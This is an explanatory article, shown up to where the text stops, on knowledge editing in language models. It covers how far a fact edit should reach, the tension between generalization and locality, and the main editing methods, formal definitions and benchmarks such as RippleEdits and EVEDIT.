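# Edit scope in language models: how far a fact edit should reach, and whether generalization trades off against locality

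## What a fact edit is and what it is meant to change

Knowledge editing, also known as model editing, means changing one fact in a trained language model's answers while leaving its other answers as they were. A language model learns facts from training text that stops at some date, so its answers can become outdated. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) give the example of a large model trained in 2019, which might still give Theresa May a higher probability than Boris Johnson as prime minister of the United Kingdom. Other answers are wrong from the start. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) worked with a question-answering model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia.

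A language model stores facts implicitly in its weights, the numbers set during training, so no one can find and correct a single row as they would in a database. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) notes that a model's answers vary with the phrasing of the question, which makes it hard even to catalogue what the model has stored. Retraining on corrected text would work in principle, but training a large model is extremely expensive, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, and new corrections are always needed.

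The problem of correcting individual errors in a neural network predates chatbots. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) studied it in image classifiers and machine translation, where a single bad output can do real harm. Practitioners could retrain from scratch with the corrected example added, which is slow and costly, or keep a lookup table that replaces the network's output on the problem input, which fails as soon as someone rewords the sentence. Changing the weights directly to correct one input can spoil the output for others, because in most networks every prediction depends on every weight. Sinitsin and colleagues trained networks from the outset so that later corrections would do less damage. On a small image benchmark, forcing a new label onto one image shifted the test error by an average of 1.77 percentage points in an ordinary network and 0.86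 points in a network trained their way.

A year later, De Cao and colleagues studied how to edit factual knowledge. Special training of that kind is impractical for a large language model, so they kept the model's training unchanged and built a separate network to propose the change in weights. They also required that a new answer to one question carry over to its paraphrases, which Sinitsin and colleagues had not required.

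### One edit and five questions

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). An edit request supplies a new object, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". This example, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), is deliberately false. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* that using a false fact makes it clear that the new answer comes from the edit and not from the original training.

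Five questions show what such an edit should and should not do.

| Question | How it relates to the edit request | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| In which city does the Eiffel Tower stand? | Paraphrase | Rome |
| Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Consequence | Italy |
| Where is the Louvre? | Neighbouring subject | Paris, as before |
| When was the Eiffel Tower completed? | Another attribute of the same subject | 1889, as before |
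| Is the Louvre still near the Eiffel Tower? | Unclear | Open to argument |

The city and country questions fall within the edit scope, the set of inputs whose answers the edit should govern. The country has to change because Rome is in Italy, and a change that follows from the edited fact in this way is called a ripple effect. The questions about the Louvre and the completion date fall outside the scope but overlap with the request. The Louvre is a neighbouring subject because it shares the relation and the original answer with the tower, and the completion date is another fact about the tower. These overlaps make both questions good tests. Meng and colleagues found that accuracy on randomly chosen unrelated facts is a poor measure of damage, since an edit is most likely to affect related subjects.

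The question about nearness is awkward because the edit request does not settle whether the Louvre moves with the tower. Before the edit, both were in Paris and near each other. Once the tower is in Rome, either the Louvre has moved too or it is no longer nearby. Most people would leave the museum in Paris, but a model that moved both would not contradict the request. The blog post *But is it really in Rome?* collects similar puzzles, such as which tower "the famous tower in Paris" now refers to, and whether the people associated with the Eiffel Tower are supposed to be in Rome too.

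Leaving doubtful cases aside, researchers judge an edit against three goals. Reliability means the edited model gives the new answer to the edit request, completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Rome. Generalization means it gives the right new answers to the other inputs in scope, such as Rome when the request is paraphrased and Italy when asked which country the tower is in. Locality, which many papers call specificity, means it behaves as before on inputs out of scope, still placing the Louvre in Paris and dating the tower to 1889.

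Papers don't all use these terms the same way. De Cao and colleagues used "reliability" for updating a fact without disturbing the others, which combines two of the goals. Some papers, including *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), count only paraphrases as generalization and score consequences separately as "portability". This is more troublesome because the two scores can differ widely. In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, using Meng and colleagues' method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). The edited model scored about 95% on paraphrases and about 51% on questions one step of reasoning away. A high generalization score in an older paper is therefore weak evidence that the model would answer "Italy".

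### Spreading too little, spreading too much

On their project page, Meng and colleagues show that the Eiffel Tower edit does more than make the model repeat a sentence. The edited GPT model treats the tower as being in Rome when given a prompt about travelling there from Berlin, and it suggests places in Rome when the prompt is about nearby sights. *But is it really in Rome?* reports a similar success, with directions to the tower that lead past the Colosseum. However, it also reports that the edited model still completed "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with "Eiffel Tower". After another edit, which made French the mother tongue of Jeff Bezos, the model gave French whenever the prompt included his name, but Spanish when the prompt called him "the founder of Amazon". These are hand-picked prompts on small, old models, so they show that the failure happens but not how often.

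An edit can also fail to reach other languages. In *Language Anisotropic Cross-Lingual Model Editing*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2022) treat translations of a request as part of its scope. They found that editors trained in a single language failed to carry edits over to others.

Edits also reach too far. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When they mentioned the Louvre before the unrelated prompt "Obama was born in", the model completed the prompt with "Rome". Fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the new fact, can do far worse. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned one part of GPT-J on false facts, they measured 99.9% reliability, 97.5% generalization and about 1% locality. In the running example, the model would place the tower in Rome but also change nearly all its answers about other things in Paris.

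An editing method can make a fact spread both too little and too far in the same edit, so the two failures are not simply opposite ends of one scale. Meng and colleagues tested several methods on the false fact that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After an edit by De Cao and colleagues' method, GPT-2 XL continued "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie, who" with the discovery of polonium, as if it had not been edited. The same edited model's output also described Robert Millikan, an unrelated physicist, as working in medicine.

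### Four families of methods

Fine-tuning is the simplest approach. It computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust each weight to make "Rome" more probable, and adjusts the weights in small steps until the model gives the new answer. Mitchell and colleagues note that fine-tuning on one example tends to overfit and so harm both generalization and locality, even with a limit on how far the weights may move.

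A trained editor network is a second, smaller network that learns beforehand how to make edits. MEND, built by Mitchell and colleagues, turns the fine-tuning gradient into a more targeted change. Its training penalizes wrong answers to paraphrases of the request and any shift in the model's output on a randomly drawn input.

Locate-then-edit methods first run experiments on the model's internals to find where it recalls facts, then make a small computed change to some of the weight matrices there. ROME changes one matrix to insert one fact. Its successor MEMIT, described in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

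Some editing methods leave the original weights unchanged and store edits in an external memory, with a scope gate that decides whether a stored edit applies to a query. SERAC, the system in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), keeps edits in a cache and uses a classifier as its scope gate. The classifier estimates how likely a new query is to fall within the scope of each edit. If it finds a match, a separate model answers from the stored edit; otherwise the original model answers.

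Simpler methods related to SERAC retrieve the stored fact as text and give it to the model along with the question. Ren and colleagues found that a plain retrieval baseline beat every weight-changing method under all the conditions they tested. Wang and colleagues would not count plain retrieval as editing, because the knowledge inside the model stays the same. That objection matters to anyone studying how models store facts, but probably much less to a user who wants the right name for the prime minister.

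### Keys and values

Locate-then-edit methods are based on an account of how a language model recalls a fact. These models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

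To locate factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues ran the model on factual prompts, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's tokens to make the right answer less likely. They then restored single internal vectors to their values from the first run to see which ones raised the right answer's probability. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the vector at the subject's last token, in a middle layer, recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLPs contributed far more there than attention did.

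They concluded that a middle-layer MLP works roughly like a store of keys and values (unrelated to the keys and values in attention). The key is the vector that enters the MLP's second weight matrix as the model processes the last token of "Eiffel Tower", and it identifies the subject. The value is the matrix's output, and it carries what the model recalls about the tower. Attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces "Paris". ROME searches for a value that leads the model to produce "Rome", then changes the matrix so that the tower's key yields that value.

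This picture explains much of the behaviour above. Any sentence that names the Eiffel Tower produces a similar key, so the edit carries over to new wordings, but "the famous tower in Paris" produces a different key, so the model still gives the old answer. The picture also suggests how locality might fail. One matrix serves many subjects, so if the Louvre's key resembles the tower's, some of the new value may come out for the Louvre too. And because the key depends mostly on the tower and little on the question, the new value also appears when the question is about the completion date. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, measured this last effect with MEMIT on three models. When asked about a different attribute of the edited subject, the models favoured the newly inserted object over the correct answer in 70 to 75% of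 cases.

### The question of a tradeoff

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, describe editing as a balance between two competing goals, adding the new fact and leaving everything else unchanged. Some results do look like a direct trade-off. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on false facts, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 96.6% of paraphrases, but still gave the old answer a higher probability on only 10.3% of prompts about neighbouring subjects. Limiting how far each weight could move raised the neighbouring-subject score to 78.6% but cut the paraphrase score to 47.9%.

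ROME scored 99.1% and 78.9% on the same two tests, which suggests that the trade-off is specific to fine-tuning. But that evidence weakened when Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues put a statement of the edit before each prompt about a neighbouring subject. ROME's score then fell much further than the unedited model's.

Xu and colleagues compare an edit's locality and generalization to precision and recall, which are the share of a classifier's hits that are correct and the share of true cases it finds. Loosening a classifier's threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, but a better classifier can improve both. For edits, the quality of the model may matter as well as the editing method. Ye and colleagues applied classic methods to recent chat models and found that the models correctly answered a high proportion of complex questions that depended on the edit. They attribute this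 to the models' ability to combine the new fact with others. If they are right, the change in weights need not carry every consequence of the edit itself. It is unclear whether wider generalization must reduce locality, or whether the losses measured so far come from particular methods, settings and metrics.

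## Formal definitions of edit scope

Whether generalization trades off against locality depends partly on which questions count towards each. If a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also says that the tower's country is Italy, that answer counts as generalization when the question about the country is in scope and as damage when it is not. Published definitions disagree on whether that question is in scope. The earliest covered little more than rewordings of the edit request, while later ones included any question whose answer the new fact changes.

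### From rewordings to affected answers

De Cao and colleagues state the aim of editing broadly. The edited model's answer should differ from the original's only if one of the revised facts influences the question. On that wording, the country question should change. Their formal definition is narrower. It takes an edit request with input $x_e$ and new answer $y_e$, and attaches two sets of inputs to it. The set $\mathcal{P}$ holds inputs that mean the same as $x_e$, such as automatically generated paraphrases. The set $\mathcal{O}$ is a finite sample that stands in for everything else anyone might ask. They then train an editor network to solve

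$$\min \sum_{x \in \mathcal{P}} L(x, y_e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\mathcal{O}) \le m.$$

Here $L$ is a loss, which is large when the edited model gives $y_e$ a low probability as the answer to $x$. $C$ measures how much the model's outputs have shifted across $\mathcal{O}$, and $m$ is the small shift allowed. Every input in $\mathcal{P}$ has the same target answer, so $\mathcal{P}$ can include paraphrases, which should all get "Rome", but not a question whose new answer is "Italy".

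The constraint applies to the model's outputs, not its weights. Earlier work had limited how far the weights could move, but De Cao and colleagues objected that even a minimal change in weights can alter many answers. Later definitions of locality are also based on outputs.

Mitchell and colleagues, who built the editor network MEND, call the set of inputs to which an edit should generalize its equivalence neighbourhood, written $N(x_e, y_e)$. For the request "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" with the answer Boris Johnson, it might contain "Who is the UK PM?" with the same answer. They score an edit by

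$$\text{ES} = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y) \sim N(x_e, y_e) \cup \{(x_e, y_e)\}} \; \mathbb{1}\{\text{argmax}_{y'}\, p_e(y' \mid x) = y\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the edited model's most probable answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average. Edit success (ES) is the model's accuracy on the request and its neighbourhood together. Pooling the two can hide a failure to generalize. If the neighbourhood contains a single paraphrase, a model that has memorized only the request still scores 50%.

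Each input in this neighbourhood has its own answer, so the notation could include the country question paired with "Italy". However, Mitchell and colleagues describe the task in terms of semantically equivalent rephrasings.

For locality they draw an input $x_{\text{loc}}$ at random, such as a question about which team Messi plays for, and compute

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{loc}}} \; \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}}) \,\|\, p_e(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\big).$$

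The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the edited model's probabilities $p_e$ have moved from the original probabilities $p$, and it is zero when the two are identical. Suppose the original model assigns probabilities of 0.9 to "Paris" and 0.1 to "Rome" as the location of the Louvre, and the edit shifts these to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The most probable answer is still "Paris", so a test that compared only the top answers would record no damage.

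*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, which introduced SERAC and was written by the same five researchers as the MEND paper, widened the definition. It defines an edit's scope as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. For the Boris Johnson edit, that set includes "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?", where the right answer is now "the UK", and "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM", where it is now "false". Under this definition, inputs in scope no longer have to share one answer. The edit can also be an instruction, such as to speak positively about jazz, instead of a question and answer.

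A hard in-scope input takes some reasoning to answer from the edit, as the Theresa May question does. A hard out-of-scope input closely resembles the edit request, but its answer should stay the same, such as a question about where the Louvre is for the Eiffel Tower edit.

The SERAC paper acknowledges that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous. In practice it relies on two sampling procedures, $I$ and $O$. $I$ supplies in-scope inputs with their correct answers, for example through hand annotation or by translating the request into another language and back. $O$ supplies out-of-scope inputs, for example by finding questions whose embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) are close to the request's. These procedures determine the scope that an editor learns and is tested on, whatever the ideal definition may be.

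The paper's QA task pairs each edit with rephrasings and with random out-of-scope questions. QA-hard keeps the same edits but adds questions whose answers follow logically from the edit and out-of-scope questions that resemble it. For example, one edit classifies the ship USS Lawrence as a Gearing-class destroyer. A hard in-scope question is whether it was a Paulding-class destroyer, and a hard out-of-scope question is what class USS Sumner belongs to.

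With ten edits applied at once to T5-large (770 million weights), MEND's edit success fell from 82% on QA to 48% on QA-hard, and its drawdown, the share of out-of-scope answers that changed, rose from 19% to 26%. SERAC's success fell only from 99% to 91%, and its drawdown stayed below 3%. A lookup table that returned the stored answer for inputs resembling the request fell from 94% success to 52%. This suggests that resemblance to the request is a fair guide to scope when scope covers only rephrasings, but a poor one when it also includes consequences.

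### The standard formulas

Yao and colleagues combined these pieces into a notation that later papers still repeat. They divide inputs into an in-scope set $I$ and an out-of-scope set $O$. The edited model $f_e$ has to give the new answer throughout $I$ and match the original model $f$ throughout $O$:

$$f_e = y_e \;\text{ on } I, \qquad f_e = f \;\text{ on } O.$$

Three averages then measure success:

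- Reliability is $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \{(x_e, y_e)\}} \mathbb{1}\{\text{argmax}_{y'} f_e(y' \mid x) = y\}$, the accuracy on the edit request.
- Generalization is $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim N(x_e, y_e)} \mathbb{1}\{\text{argmax}_{y'} f_e(y' \mid x) = y\}$, the accuracy on the equivalence neighbourhood.
- Locality is $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim O(x_e, y_e)} \mathbb{1}\{f_e(x) = f(x)\}$, the share of out-of-scope inputs on which the two models agree.

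This separates the two scores that MEND's formula had pooled, and it replaces the comparison of probabilities with a comparison of answers.

It also again uses the single answer $y_e$ for everything in scope. Taken literally, the first formula requires the edited model to give "Rome" as the tower's country if that question is in scope, and "France" if it is not. Yao and colleagues avoid this by putting an edit's consequences in a separate set, $P(x_e, y_e)$, and they call accuracy on that set portability. One of their examples changes the university that Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. Asked which city Humphrey lived in as a student, the edited model should answer Ann Arbor instead of Dublin.

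Portability and generalization have the same formula and differ only in which questions a test's designer assigns to each. That choice can decide how good a method looks. When Yao and colleagues edited GPT-J with SERAC, the method scored 90% on generalization and 5.5% on portability questions like the one about Ann Arbor.

The table below applies four definitions to the Eiffel Tower edit: De Cao and colleagues' set of equivalent inputs, MEND's equivalence neighbourhood, SERAC's set of affected answers, and the standard formulas.

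| Question | Equivalent inputs | Equivalence neighbourhood | Affected answers | Standard formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In which city does the Eiffel Tower stand? | Rome | Rome | Rome | Rome |
| Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | France, as before | No verdict | Italy | Italy, scored as portability |
| Where is the Louvre? | Paris, as before | Paris, as before | Paris, as before | Paris, as before |
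| When was the Eiffel Tower completed? | 1889, as before | 1889, as before | 1889, as before | 1889, as before |
| Is the Louvre still near the Eiffel Tower? | Yes, as before | No verdict | Depends on the true answer, which is unclear | No verdict |

The definitions agree on the paraphrase, the Louvre and the completion date, but differ on the country and on nearness. Read literally, De Cao and colleagues' formal definition gives "France" for the country because it requires every prediction outside the paraphrases to stay the same. The equivalence neighbourhood doesn't determine an answer for the country because that question is neither a rephrasing of the request nor unrelated to it.

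### Wordings or consequences

Papers from 2026 still use both meanings of scope. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) divides inputs into in-scope and out-of-scope. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists reliability, generalization to paraphrases and locality as the traditionally evaluated properties, and mentions tests of an edit's consequences separately. One such test, *MQuAKE* (2023), is based on the idea that an edit making Rishi Sunak prime minister should also change the answer to who is married to the prime minister.

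*Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines generality to cover both paraphrases and any question whose answer logically depends on the edited fact. Ye and colleagues use "generalization" only for applying the new fact in complex tasks that the model has not seen, so a model that handled only paraphrases would hardly count as generalizing.

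Defining edit scope as a set of wordings gives it a fairly clear boundary. Wang and colleagues define the in-scope inputs as all texts that express the edited subject and relation, including texts in other languages. The boundary is less clear when a question uses a different name for the subject. For example, "In which city does the Iron Lady stand?" uses a nickname for the Eiffel Tower but asks the same thing as the edit request. Yao and colleagues would count this question under portability rather than generalization. ROME, applied to GPT-J, had only 37% accuracy on such questions, far below its score on ordinary paraphrases.

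The consequences of an edit have no such boundary. Wang and colleagues construct them by joining the edited relation to a second fact already in the model, such as that Rome is in Italy. Repeating the step leads to Italy's currency, its head of state and so on without limit. How far a model can be expected to follow these consequences also depends on which other facts it contains, so Yao and colleagues removed questions whose second fact the unedited model could not supply.

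The wider definition is surely better for someone who wants a corrected model, because a model that places the tower in Rome and also in France contradicts itself. The narrower definition is easier to test, but it can make generalization and locality appear to conflict. If a locality test treats everything except paraphrases as out of scope, each correct ripple effect lowers the locality score, so a method that carries edits further will look more destructive even when all its new answers are right.

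### Unchanged or still correct

Locality can mean that the edited model answers as it did before, or that it still answers correctly. De Cao and colleagues measure both. Retain accuracy is the share of original predictions that the edit leaves unchanged, whether or not they were right. Performance deterioration is one minus the ratio of the edited model's test accuracy to the original's, so a fall from 80% to 76% gives 0.05.

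Accuracy and retention diverge wherever the original model was wrong. Suppose it dated the Eiffel Tower to 1899. If the edited model outputs the correct date, 1889, accuracy rises and retention falls. If it outputs 1879, retention falls by the same amount and accuracy doesn't change.

De Cao and colleagues argue that an edit should preserve the model's other predictions, even the wrong ones. People who run a model in production may have analysed and tested its behaviour, and an edit that changes other answers makes that work less reliable. De Cao and colleagues also want to preserve the model's probabilities, because other software may depend on them. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing* likewise requires outputs identical to those of the unedited model.

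Comparing the edited model with the original also avoids the need for reference answers, which are often unreliable. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a human inspection of 128 samples from CounterFact, a dataset of false facts that Meng and colleagues built to test edits. The inspectors judged 12.5% of the in-scope examples and 36.9% of the out-of-scope examples to be wrongly labelled. Wrong reference answers distort a correctness score but don't affect a comparison between two models.

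Still, the "unchanged" criterion counts an accidental correction as damage, even though few users would mind the correction. It seems the better measure of whether an edit stayed within its intended scope, but less useful for judging whether the edit made the model worse to use.

### A sample in place of everything else

Wang and colleagues define editing as a constrained optimization problem in which the method should minimize the model's error on in-scope inputs while leaving its output unchanged on every other input. They add that no one can check this constraint in practice, because the space of possible inputs is extremely large or even infinite. Researchers therefore compute a locality score from the model's behaviour on a limited set of out-of-scope inputs chosen in advance.

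The choice can change how well a method scores. Chen and colleagues applied 1,024 edits one after another and tested SERAC on two kinds of out-of-scope question. SERAC preserved 89% of the original answers to questions about a neighbouring subject, such as the Louvre, but only 33% for questions about another attribute of the edited subject, such as the tower's completion date. Chen and colleagues think SERAC relies too heavily on the subject's name to decide which edits are relevant. Their own system, EREN, stores edits as written notes and uses the language model to check whether any note answers the question. It preserved 97% of the original answers on the first kind of question and 96% on the second.

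Random out-of-scope questions make an easy test. Questions closer to the edit request make a harder one, but they are more likely to be in scope after all. An example from *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* seems to have this problem. The edit is the claim that only 7 of the 16 teams in the AFC, an American football conference, reached the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018. The out-of-scope input is the claim that fewer than half of the teams did so between 1995 and 2017. This follows from the edit, since no more teams could have reached it in the shorter period. A model that accepted the second claim because of the edit would be reasoning correctly, but the test could penalize it for changing its answer.

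### The scope of several edits

People rarely edit a model just once. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* defines the scope of a group of edits as the union of their individual scopes, as does Wang and colleagues' survey. Chen and colleagues point out that this definition is wrong, because edits taken together can imply things that none of them implies alone.

Suppose one edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome and another moves the Louvre to Rome.

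| Question | Before | Tower edit only | Louvre edit only | Both edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre both in Rome? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Are the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre in the same city? | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Neither edit alone changes the answer about Rome, so that question lies outside the union of the two scopes, but with both edits in place the answer must change. The question about the same city shows the opposite error. It is in the union because each edit alone changes its answer, but after both edits the correct answer is the model's original one.

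Chen and colleagues instead define the scope of a set of edits as all the input-output pairs that the edits jointly imply. Under their definition, adding an edit can change the right answers for earlier edits. This matters for tests that apply thousands of edits at once. "Where is the Louvre?" is a sound locality test for the tower edit alone. After the Louvre edit, however, the right answer is "Rome", and a test that still expects "Paris" will penalize a correct model.

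The definition also affects how methods work. SERAC answers each query using only the stored edit it ranks as most relevant, which limits interference between edits but prevents it from combining them. EREN can retrieve several notes. Chen and colleagues tested it on 512 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions draw on more than one passage, and stored the passages as edits. EREN answered 39% correctly with one retrieved note, 61% with the next larger number tested and 71% with the most. Over the same range, the share of unrelated questions on which it kept its original answer fell from 96% to 89%. Chen and colleagues attribute a similar decline on CounterFact to the additional notes, which are more often irrelevant and can distract the model.

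## When logic does not settle what an edit should change

A definition that puts every affected answer in scope, as SERAC's does, requires a way to determine which answers an edit affects. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, wrote rules for this by hand. They treat a model's knowledge as a graph of subject-relation-object facts, and define an edit's ripple effects as the facts to add, change or delete in that graph. Usage of the term has since shifted, and *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) uses it for unintended changes to other facts. Cohen and colleagues used their rules to build RippleEdits, a benchmark that later papers also use. For some edits, though, the rules give one answer where the edit request allows several.

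### The six criteria of RippleEdits

An edit's consequences can go on without limit, so RippleEdits tests only facts within two steps of the edited subject or object. It groups its tests under six criteria, which Cohen and colleagues illustrate with an edit that gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | What it tests | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
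| Logical generalization | Facts that follow from the logic of the relation | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The edit combined with a fact about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The edit reached from a different subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Another name for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling too |
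| Preservation | Other objects of the same relation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Two of the six RippleEdits criteria, preservation and relation specificity, measure locality. The other four measure generalization, defined broadly to include an edit's consequences. RippleEdits has no questions about neighbouring subjects such as the Louvre, because older benchmarks already cover them.

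The facts come from Wikidata, a public database. For each of 54 relations, Cohen and colleagues listed the other relations that depend on it and wrote a rule for computing each new answer. There are 2,000 edits based on real recent changes, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones, for a total of 4,000, although the paper's abstract gives 5,000. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions on average.

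Before scoring a method, they dropped the edits that had failed and the questions whose supporting facts the unedited model didn't know. On GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three groups of edits, the remaining questions gave these accuracies:

| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |
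| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |

Subject aliasing was much easier, with scores of at least 86.8% in every setting. Logical generalization was harder for popular subjects, perhaps because more facts depend on them. On GPT-J, ROME's logical generalization score was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

A baseline that changed no weights did best overall. It put "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question. Averaged over the three groups, it beat ROME by more than 10 points on the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA.

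Those models are now old, so their scores are mostly of historical interest, but the baseline still leads. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, gave several methods the same 100 edits and checked that each edit had taken effect. Retrieving the new fact and adding it to the prompt scored 40% on GPT-J and 44% on the newer Qwen2.5-7B. ROME scored 13% and 15%. AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT that restricts the weight change to protect stored facts, scored 14% and 17%. The unedited Qwen model also scored 15%, so ROME brought no improvement there. With only 100 edits, differences of two or three points mean little, but retrieval beat both weight-editing methods by at least 26 points on each model.

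Later papers also found problems with the scoring. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that dropping failed edits means each method is scored on different questions. In its own tests, the scores covered from 18 to 99 edits out of 100. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, kept all the questions and found that about 30% of the answers appear word for word in the edit, so a model can get them right by repeating it. When they continued training a small Llama model on each new fact, accuracy on these generalization questions rose from 11.6% to 76.0%, but on the other generalization questions it fell from 9.2% to 7.8%. Putting the fact in the prompt instead raised accuracy on those other questions to 22.4%, which their own trained editor only matched. They also object that many questions concern obscure people and places that the model knew nothing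 about before the edit.

### Who is Prince's mother?

*ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalization the most challenging of the six criteria, and the scores in *SUIT* (2025) fit that description fairly well. On 100 popular edits, AlphaEdit correctly answered every aliasing and preservation question, but only 21% of those on logical generalization and none on Compositionality II. Some of this difficulty may come from the tests.

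In the Prince example, relation specificity means that adding a sibling should leave his mother unchanged. But when Cohen and colleagues explain how they wrote their rules, they give one that derives a person's mother from a sibling's mother. By that rule, Carminowe's mother becomes Prince's mother too, and the answer should change. Neither treatment is illogical, because if the two men have different recorded mothers, either one record is wrong or they are half-brothers, and the edit request doesn't indicate which.

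The benchmark's quality check would not have caught this. Cohen and colleagues inspected 200 questions and found that all made sense and 98.5% were grammatical, but they did not check whether each expected answer followed from the edit.

The same doubt applies to some of the recorded failures. With the edit in the prompt, GPT-3 declined to answer 49 of 100 logical generalization questions, against 28 for the much smaller LLaMA. RippleEdits counts an answer such as "unknown" as wrong, though it would be the best answer to a question that the edit leaves open. Nobody has separated refusals on such questions from refusals on questions that the edit settles, so it is hard to say how much of GPT-3's low score on this criterion reflects real errors.

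### Deduction anchors and editing boundaries

*EVEDIT* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general theory of such cases. It represents a system's knowledge as a set $\mathcal{K}$ of propositions that the system takes to be true. The deductive closure $\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{K})$ is everything that follows logically from $\mathcal{K}$, and a set is closed if it contains all its consequences. A language model counts as knowing a proposition if it gives the corresponding answer a probability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a model knows where the Louvre is if it gives "Paris" a probability of at least 0.8.

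Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the edit. The deduction anchor $\mathcal{K}^{\mathcal{E}}$ is the part of the old knowledge that stays true throughout the edit. The editing boundary $\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{K}^{\mathcal{E}} \cup \mathcal{E})$ is everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together. Editing means removing each old belief that the boundary contradicts, adding the edit, and drawing all the consequences:

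$$\mathcal{K}^D = \{p \in \mathcal{K} : \neg p \in \mathcal{B}(\mathcal{K}^{\mathcal{E}} \cup \mathcal{E})\}, \qquad \mathcal{K}' = \mathcal{B}\big((\mathcal{K} \setminus \mathcal{K}^D) \cup \mathcal{E}\big).$$

Suppose the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome and the anchor contains "Rome is in Italy". Together they imply that the tower is in Italy, which contradicts "the Eiffel Tower is in France". The belief that the tower is in France therefore goes into the set of removals $\mathcal{K}^D$, and the new knowledge $\mathcal{K}'$ includes "the Eiffel Tower is in Italy".

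To keep the result consistent, nothing that follows from the surviving beliefs may contradict the boundary:

$$\forall k \in \mathcal{B}(\mathcal{K} \setminus \mathcal{K}^D): \; \neg k \notin \mathcal{B}(\mathcal{K}^{\mathcal{E}} \cup \mathcal{E}).$$

Three theorems concern anchors that break this condition. Two of them apply to edits that are both counterfactual, meaning that they contradict something in $\mathcal{K}$, and non-local. An edit is non-local if there are two old beliefs $p$ and $q$ that it allows separately but not together:

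$$\neg p \notin \mathcal{B}(\mathcal{E}), \quad \neg q \notin \mathcal{B}(\mathcal{E}), \quad \text{but} \quad (\neg p) \lor (\neg q) \in \mathcal{B}(\mathcal{E}).$$

The theorems are:

- Knowledge explosion: if the condition fails, then $\mathcal{K}' = \mathcal{U}$, the set of all propositions. The edited system contains a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.
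- No-anchor fallacy: for a counterfactual, non-local edit, some anchor $\mathcal{K}^{\mathcal{E}} \subseteq \mathcal{K}$ meets the condition, but the empty anchor $\varnothing$ does not.
- Max-anchor fallacy: for such an edit, the anchor $\{p \in \mathcal{K} : \neg p \notin \mathcal{B}(\mathcal{E})\}$, which keeps every old belief that the edit does not contradict by itself, fails the condition too.

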